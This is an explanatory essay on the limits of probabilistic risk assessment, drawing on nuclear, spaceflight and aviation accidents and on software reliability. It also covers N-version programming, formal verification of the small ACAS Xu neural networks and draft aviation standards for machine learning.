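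Risk models have also revealed dangers before an accident did. Analysts used to concentrate on reactors at full power because they assumed that a plant posed little risk when it was shut down or running at low power. A French study in 1990 calculated that core damage could be about as frequent in those conditions as at full power, and the NRC then commissioned similar analyses of two American plants. PRAs have also led owners to correct weaknesses specific to their own plants, which they could not have identified from a worldwide average. The NRC says that a decision should never be based on the numbers alone.

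Downer's account may also give tests too little credit. The old record applies to a changed airliner only if the change is small enough, and engineers use tests and models to decide whether it is. The 787's wing joint came apart at just above the limit load during a test rather than in service.

The reply is strongest where analysts use a model to compare options or find weak points, and weakest where they use it to support a very low absolute figure for a new design. According to the NRC, PRAs for new reactor designs give core damage rates between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. NUREG-1150 advised caution about any figure below 10⁻⁵, because the analysis might have missed some events. Even 400 reactors of one new design would have to run for 7,500 years without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 10⁻⁶.

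## How these analyses have gone wrong

Accident investigators often have to explain why engineers had considered the accident so unlikely. Several of their reports describe errors in the risk analysis, most of which a careful reviewer could have spotted before the accident.

### Shared causes: the flood at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six reactors and thirteen emergency diesel generators to power the cooling if the grid failed. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off the grid. The three reactors in operation shut down, and the twelve available generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. Seawater poured into the basements that held most of the generators and the switchgear, the panels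 that distribute their power. Only one generator, which was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, kept supplying power, and operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6. Over the next few days, the three reactors that had been running melted down.

If twelve generators each fail once in 100 demands, multiplying their failure probabilities gives 10⁻²⁴, but that figure is meaningless if one flood can stop nearly all of them. If such a flood comes once in 1,000 years, and the earthquake that causes it also cuts off the grid, the plant will lose power about once in 1,000 years however many generators are in the basements. A beta factor estimated from ordinary generator breakdowns would not have corrected the error, because records of those breakdowns contain hardly any floods.

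A reviewer could have found the weakness by checking a site plan for equipment that a single flood, fire or explosion could reach. International Business Times reports, citing the final report of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that analysts using a new method had warned a few years earlier, between 2007 and 2009, that an earthquake of magnitude 8.3 off Fukushima could send a tsunami into the plant. The agency criticised TEPCO for failing to act on the warnings. It also found that the plant had weaknesses that nobody had fully evaluated with a probabilistic safety assessment, as IAEA standards recommend. The accident is therefore stronger evidence against omitting floods from an analysis than against using fault trees. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable", according to *Complacency contributed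 to Fukushima accident, says Amano* in World Nuclear News.

Reactor engineers had known about this kind of failure for decades. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, because builders had run their cables closer together than the plant's separation rules allowed. After five and a half hours, operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and their only source of cooling water was a small pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, listed the main events that can cause shared failures, including fires, earthquakes, floods and tsunamis. They recommended protecting plants against each of these directly, because they did not believe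 analysts could trace all the combinations of failures that might follow.

### Numbers without a model behind them

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

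The record of earlier rockets did not support the managers. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for a mature design and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 probably could not be achieved. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew and argued that, because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

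The estimates for the shuttle's main engines disagreed just as widely:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant about one failure per 500 missions for each engine. The estimate is crude, but anyone can check and dispute each step, which nobody could do with the managers' figure.

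Engineers had also seen warning signs in the O-rings. After earlier flights, they found that hot gas had eroded some of the rings, in one case to a depth of one third of the radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so any erosion meant that the joint was behaving in a way they did not understand. NASA did have a formula that predicted the depth of erosion. It assumed that erosion increased with the heat to the power of 0.58, an exponent that came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high.

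In 2011, as the shuttle programme ended, NASA analysts applied a full probabilistic risk assessment to its past flights. They estimated that each of the earliest flights had roughly a 1 in 10 chance of losing the shuttle, so even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been too optimistic. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been about 8%. At the engineers' figure, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights would have been 22%, and at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 1 in 4,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the engineers, because the analysts in 2011 knew about faults that only later flights had revealed.

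### Using a model outside its tested range

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers tried to work out how badly it had damaged the heat shield. They used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply a projectile will penetrate the shield's tiles. Engineers had derived it from an equation for micrometeoroid damage and adjusted it to fit tests with small projectiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared the formula's tested or validated limits with the values for Columbia:

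| Property of the projectile | Limits for Crater | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 |

The debris's density and speed were within the tested limits, but its volume was 400 times the limit. Nobody had tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle. Any reviewer with the inputs and the test records could have made this comparison during the flight.

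Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this alarming result because Crater had predicted more damage than actually occurred in tests, and because the formula left out a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. But the tests had shown this overestimation only for small projectiles. The engineers therefore went outside the tested range twice, first to calculate the damage and then to argue that the calculation was too pessimistic.

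The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon, and the engineers assessed it with a similar formula based on tests with ice. The formula predicted that debris would break through if it struck at more than 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam striking at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that the edge would survive. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no further analysis of the edge. The Board found, in an account reprinted by Spaceflight Now, that nobody fully presented the uncertainties to the mission's managers. The managers also declined to request images of the wing, which might have settled the question without a model.

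The foam had in fact broken through the wing's front edge. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. When investigators later fired a similar block of foam at a panel from a wing's front edge, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

### Assuming how people will react

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. It therefore added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

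Aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure by the severity of its effects, and they must show that more severe failures are rarer. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed this decision in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily notice the resulting movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

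MCAS's rating as a "major" hazard depended heavily on assumptions about how pilots would respond if it activated wrongly. Under the guidance used for that rating, a major failure can occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. If MCAS activated wrongly as often as its rating allowed, pilots would have to cope with it in all but one case in 10,000 to keep the rate of crashes below one in a billion hours. Showing this directly in a simulator would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

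Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, not the faulty sensor that could cause it. In a real flight, the faulty sensor would also make the control column shake, to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator did not face these effects. A reviewer could have noticed the omission by tracing a single sensor fault to every instrument and alarm it would affect.

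On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. One of its angle-of-attack sensors read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few activations. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar fault, killing 157 people. Its crew apparently switched off the electric control of the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but switched it back on shortly before the crash.

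A different crew had the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but eventually switched off the electric control and landed safely. That flight was a precursor in the NRC's sense, because only the crew's response prevented an accident. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed.

### Understated uncertainty: the Lewis review

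In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the *Reactor Safety Study*, WASH-1400. The group included past critics and defenders of the study. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed.

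Their clearest example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter a reactor's core. WASH-1400 estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to enter. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If rods fail independently, all three fail with a probability of (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². The study took this as a lower bound. For an upper bound, it assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all of them do, which gives 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. It then took the geometric mean of the two bounds as its estimate:

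√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. The study had no evidence for preferring one kind of average to the other, and the lower bound was absurdly low because it assumed that the rods were fully independent, which nobody believed. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and would have preferred a range to a single number. A reviewer can check for this kind of error by replacing one arbitrary choice with another equally reasonable one. If the answer changes by a factor of 500, a stated uncertainty of a factor of five cannot be right.

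The NRC's staff had some direct evidence about shutdown systems. During a test at a reactor in Germany, operators had found the whole system inoperable. This was the only such case in 659 reactor-years, a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. If monthly tests leave such a fault undetected for two weeks on average, the system is out of action for about 6 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. The chance that it fails when needed is therefore also about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is four to five times WASH-1400's estimate.

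Lewis and colleagues also criticised the study's analysis of the Browns Ferry fire. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the study estimated how likely they were to have failed sooner, when the reactor needed more cooling. It assumed that they failed at random at a constant rate, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours, which gives a 63% chance of an earlier failure. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and stopped because it was empty. The same reasoning would give a car that ran out of fuel after 250 miles on a full tank about a 14% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next one.

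The power industry disagreed with the reviewers more about the probabilities than about the uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the review with earlier work for the industry's research institute, concludes that WASH-1400's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and that its error ranges were too small by a factor of 13. In a response to the review quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC said it no longer considered WASH-1400's estimate of overall risk reliable.

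### What WASH-1400 got right

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and recommended that the NRC speed up and expand its use. They thought WASH-1400 had been best at working out how accidents could unfold and which were most likely. Its analysts had found, for example, that a problem with check valves contributed most to the risk of a meltdown in one type of reactor, and owners of the affected plants had already dealt with it. Some of the study's errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. It gave operators little credit for improvising, although improvisation had saved Browns Ferry.

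When designers and regulators were concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe, WASH-1400 concluded that small leaks, transients and human errors contributed substantially to the risk. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation still did not adequately reflect this finding.

Six months later, on 28 March 1979, the normal supply of water to the steam generators failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Other readings misled them into thinking that the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

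The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error, so it supports WASH-1400's ranking of the dangers. It supports the study's probabilities less strongly, because the operators' decisive mistake was a kind that analysts struggle to include in such estimates. Lewis and colleagues had warned that operators might make an accident much worse "in ways that are intrinsically hard to analyze".

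### Accidents in which every part works

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson raises a more fundamental objection, that many modern accidents involve no broken part. Each part meets its specification, and the accident comes from how the parts interact. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The sensors in its legs were meant to detect the ground, but they could also produce a brief signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software probably registered this signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as their designers knew they could and the software followed its requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

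Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands each controller can give and what information it receives. For each command, they ask four questions:

- Could it be dangerous not to give the command?
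- Could it be dangerous to give it?
- Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Could it stop too soon or last too long?

Finally, they look for why a controller might act in one of these ways, including false beliefs about the state of the system. For the 737 MAX, one dangerous action would be MCAS pushing the nose down when the aircraft is not close to a stall. Another would be the pilots failing to switch off the stabiliser's electric control in time. An analyst who asked why they might fail would have to consider what they could see and hear at that moment, which Boeing's simulator tests left out. But the right question is much easier to find after the accident.

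Advocates of STPA, who did much of the work comparing it with fault trees, report that it has found dangerous scenarios that fault trees missed, especially ones involving software. A longer list of scenarios is useful only if some of the extra ones matter. STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson considers this an advantage, because she doubts that anyone can give meaningful probabilities for software errors or human decisions. But without probabilities, STPA alone cannot support a claim that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours.

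Defenders of fault trees reply that a tree can include these interactions. For the Mars Polar Lander, the top event would be an early engine shutdown, and one branch would be a false landing signal when the legs unfold. NASA's fault tree handbook recommends a three-way checklist that already includes sound parts that receive a wrong command. Lewis and colleagues similarly said that fault trees and event trees cannot be fundamentally flawed, because they only put logic into practice. But they accepted that branches with only two outcomes are awkward for describing some things, such as fires of varying size and valves that leak without failing completely.

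A fault tree can include a hazardous interaction between working parts, but only if someone has thought of it. If nobody realises that unfolding a lander's leg can register as a landing, the tree will lack that branch. STPA's questions about commands seem more likely to lead analysts to such interactions than a search for broken parts. Analysts can use STPA to find scenarios, then add them to a fault tree where there are data to support probabilities.

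### Completeness

A complete risk model would include every way the system can fail. Lewis and colleagues considered this impossible even in principle. They asked instead whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if including it would at least double the total risk.

Members of the group that reviewed WASH-1400 disagreed about how much unknown accident sequences could add to its risk estimate. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a new sequence that would double the estimate. Some members concluded that unknown sequences could raise it by at most a small multiple. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that any analysis of such a complex system could show that a meltdown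 was much less likely than the operating record alone implied.

That operating record was the only evidence in the debate that covered unknown failures as well as known ones, since it would include a meltdown from any cause. But so few reactor-years had passed that an accident sequence missing from the model could have been many times more likely than all the modeled sequences combined without contradicting the record.

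Rerunning the calculation does not reveal a failure that was left off its list, because every run uses the same list. The evidence has to come from outside the model, as it did when O-rings eroded, cables burned at Browns Ferry and the first Lion Air crew struggled with a faulty sensor.

When the calculated probability of failure is very low, a small chance that the model omits a type of failure can add more to the expected rate than all the failures it includes. Suppose a model gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the analyst who built it thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it omits a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The possible omission adds 10⁻⁸ per hour to the expected rate, ten times the rate the model gives. Making every part in the model twice as reliable would reduce the total by less than 10%.

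## Software, which has no failure rate of its own

Most basic events in a fault tree are failures of physical parts, such as a pump seizing or a valve sticking. Software does not wear out, so every software failure comes from a design fault, an error present from the start. A program that fails today would have failed on its first day in service if it had received the same input in the same state.

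*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), an early version of their 1993 paper, concludes that a program is in this sense either correct or incorrect. It seems to fail at random only because its inputs arrive more or less at random. If one input in a billion triggers a fault and the program takes ten inputs a second, it will fail about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. An engineer can't look up this rate in a handbook, because it would be different on an aircraft where that input was more or less common.

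Duplicating the program doesn't help either. Two copies on separate computers receive the same input and fail together, which amounts to a beta factor of 100%. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way in 1996. Its main and backup guidance units ran the same software, and both shut down when a number grew too large for the space reserved for it. The code came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had never produced such a large number.

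### Three versions of one program

A natural remedy is to have separate teams write different versions of the program from the same specification and put their outputs to a vote. Engineers call this N-version programming. If the versions fail independently, voting makes failure much less likely, as Butler and Finelli show for three versions that each fail with probability p on any given run.

A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same run. There are three pairs, and each pair fails together with probability p². Adding these counts a triple failure three times, so the analyst subtracts it twice:

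P(system fails on one run) = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 10⁻⁶, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. If the program runs once a second, or 3,600 times an hour, the system's probability of failure is about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each version alone would fail about once every 12 days.

Without independence, the same three versions could have a system failure probability as low as zero, if no two of them ever failed on the same input. Butler and Finelli take the upper end of the range to be about 10⁻² per hour, which assumes that the system fails whenever any version does. (The true maximum for a majority vote is half of that, because each system failure requires at least two versions to fail.) Assuming independence can therefore lower the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude.

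Measuring how often the versions fail together would settle the matter, but it takes as long as testing the whole system. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a tester would have to show that each pair of versions fails together less than about once in 10¹² runs, which would take 32,000 years at one run a second.

A shorter test can make versions seem independent when they are not. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. No feasible experiment can confirm independence at the rates that matter here, though one can refute it when the versions often fail together.

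### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, and they published the result two years later in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests.

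They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the discrepancy was far larger than that level requires.

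They found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results when a computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification, and programs from different universities also shared failures. Some parts of the problem were evidently harder than others, and people tended to make mistakes in those parts.

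A simple example shows why this is enough to make the versions' failures dependent. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on 10% of the hard ones, and none fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs. They actually do so once in 10,000, even though their failures on the hard inputs are unrelated. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes this explanation, which earlier theorists had worked out in general form. The probability of a joint failure is the product of the two separate probabilities plus a term for how closely the inputs that are hard for one version match those that are hard for the other. Nobody knows how to measure that term for a particular system.

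The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. In the example above, two versions are still ten times better than one. Burns and Littlewood note in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that even Knight and Leveson's data show considerable benefits on average. Diversity is also easier to justify where a disagreement between versions leads to a safe state. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the flaps and slats. If their outputs differed for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures.

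Cost used to limit the number of versions. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting again with many versions of one specification. Versions from the same model, or from models trained on similar text, could easily share misconceptions, so multiplying their failure rates would be at least as risky as it was in 1986.

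### Standards, caps and placeholders

Since nobody could measure the failure rates that regulators wanted, the aviation industry regulated how developers work. Its main standard, DO-178C, sorts software by the worst effect its failure could have and sets more objectives for the more dangerous levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
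| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and branch, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and branch |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements, but no set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

For example, developers must trace code back to written requirements and have other people check the work. The standard attaches no failure rate to any level. The main evidence for it is the record of the aircraft that use such software, which fits Downer's view that aviation relies more on experience than on prediction.

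Littlewood and Rushby suggest another way to understand what these processes achieve. The probability that a program fails is the probability that it contains a dangerous fault, multiplied by the probability that it fails if the fault is present. If one program in 1,000 has such a fault, and the fault causes a failure once in a million hours, the expected failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Extensive checking reduces the probability that the program contains a fault. But every aircraft of a type runs the same program, so either the whole fleet has the fault or none of it does.

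According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly accept no claim of a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a single system, whatever the evidence. This cap allows for doubts that remain after analysis, such as whether the requirements were right. Guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures.

A fault tree still needs a failure rate for the software. Analysts often enter an absurdly low one, and *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that this can direct attention to the wrong part. In its example, a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and part C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. If the analyst gives the program a rate of 10⁻³¹, part C accounts for practically all the risk. If the evidence supports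 only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as part C, and engineers should improve them first.

### A second channel that may be perfect

At Sizewell B, the reactor's primary protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system, which could also shut the reactor down, was much simpler and did not depend on software. Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities would assume that they fail independently, the mistake that Knight and Leveson exposed, so Littlewood and Rushby looked for a different pair of quantities to multiply.

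Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. For A, they use pA, the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For B, they use pB, the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that would ever make it fail. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system then fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect.
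3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B and does not vary from demand to demand. If pA and pB are known, learning that A has failed on this demand reveals nothing about it.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

Hard demands don't undermine this result, as they do for two ordinary versions, because they make A more likely to fail but don't change whether B has a fault.

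In practice, assessors don't know pA and pB, and the same discovery could change their estimates of both. If A fails in a test because its developers misread the requirements, B's developers may have misread them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for problems common to both channels and assume that the system always fails if there is one. With PA and PB as the assessors' estimates, the bound becomes approximately

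P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + PA × PB

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Tests can support the estimate for A. Improving either channel would help only a little, because the bound cannot fall below C. With this value of C, it could not reach the 10⁻⁷ required for Sizewell B's whole protection system.

The weakest part of the argument is PB. Littlewood and Rushby admit that assessors have no experience in estimating the probability of perfection, and they chose 10⁻² to be cautious. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes to use the operating record of earlier, similar systems. A second channel can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is usually just expensive, but an unnecessary intervention in flight can be dangerous.

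Burns and Littlewood give an example of how the two channels might differ in a control system that must always meet its deadlines. Channel A has all the functions, and engineers measure how long its tasks take. Channel B contains only the critical calculations, runs them on a fixed schedule, and is simple enough for engineers to calculate the longest time each can take.

### Proof and its specification

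Evidence that a channel is perfect can include a formal proof, in which a computer uses logic to check that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input, including those no one has tested. The proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right.

In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the system used whichever one it rated as healthier. Both had known faults, and the one it chose could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device that monitored fuel levels could have warned the crew, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a mistaken idea of what "healthy" meant, which had shaped the requirements for both the fuel computers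 and the warning computer. Proving that each program met its requirements would not have corrected this mistake. They therefore recommend checking properties taken from the safety case for the whole system, such as how much fuel each tank must hold.

### When a number is possible

Some software is simple enough to test on every input. Ashmore's team ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core for a control program already in use. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible inputs, so 32 cores running at that rate could test them all in under four hours. Testing every input leaves no doubt about rare ones, provided that the procedure for checking the answers is right. For a larger monitoring program, it may be enough to test all the inputs that require it to act.

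Where full testing is impossible, operating history can support a failure-rate estimate if the earlier conditions hold. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, think such evaluation should be routine. Under the general industrial standard IEC 61508, a safety function has a required failure rate, but developers follow recommended methods for the software and don't have to demonstrate its share of that rate. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had demonstrated that share adequately to assessors. Even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten would let an analyst replace Ashmore's 10⁻³¹ with a meaningful number.

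### Proving properties of a small neural network

Like other software, a neural network in an aircraft has design faults that produce the wrong output every time a certain input occurs. But training sets its weights, so engineers cannot trace each weight to a requirement. The usual measures of test coverage also become useless. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

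Researchers have nevertheless proved properties of some small networks. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has five possible advisories, which are no conflict and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each has 300 internal neurons and takes five inputs, which are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores each advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

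*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked properties of these networks. One property is that the network must not rate "no conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. These conditions cover far too many combinations of inputs to test one by one, but the structure of the network allows a proof for all of them.

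Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. It therefore has two modes, and in each its output follows a straight line. Consider a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and the network adds the two. The claim to prove is that the sum never exceeds 1. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. Splitting the range at zero gives a tighter bound. When x is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is x, which is at most 1. When x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so the claim holds.

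With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues avoided most of them by ruling out modes that a neuron could not enter within the input ranges, and by splitting into cases only when necessary. They proved the property above for all 42 networks to which it applied. They also found an input that made a network violate another property, and a third check ran out of time. They showed that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Newer tools answer most of the ACAS Xu questions within minutes, but network size remains a serious obstacle.

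Unlike outcome sampling, such a proof can rule out the specified failure within the input ranges without an analyst knowing how often each input will occur. It doesn't cover inputs outside those ranges, the accuracy of the sensors, or whether the aircraft turns in time. It also depends on someone having specified the right property. If the proof assumes exact arithmetic, rounding on the aircraft's computer may still cause a violation, much as it did for the students who compared cosines.

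Engineers could state the properties because the five inputs have physical meanings. For a network that finds runways in camera images, nobody can write down in terms of pixels which images show a runway. Engineers can prove that small changes to a chosen image won't change the network's answer, but the proof covers only images close to that one. For a large language model, even the right answers are hard to specify.

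### Aviation rules for machine learning in 2026

Regulators have responded mainly by keeping neural networks away from the most dangerous functions. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing their first one for machine learning. The draft, described in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It applies only up to level C, which means functions whose failure would have an effect no worse than "major". Publication was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The limit depends on rating severity correctly, and Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as only "major".

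The draft treats a finished network the way Butler and Finelli treated ordinary software, as either correct or incorrect. But it also equates safety with performance above a threshold and an accepted level of error, which is hard to reconcile with the first view. A network that meets a 99% target is acceptable by the threshold standard, but it can still give a wrong answer to one input in a hundred, and the target doesn't specify which ones.

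In Europe, EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers. In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the network will operate and to show that the training data represent them. Applicants must also give a numerical bound on how well the network will perform on new inputs. Such bounds usually assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they share the main weakness of outcome sampling.

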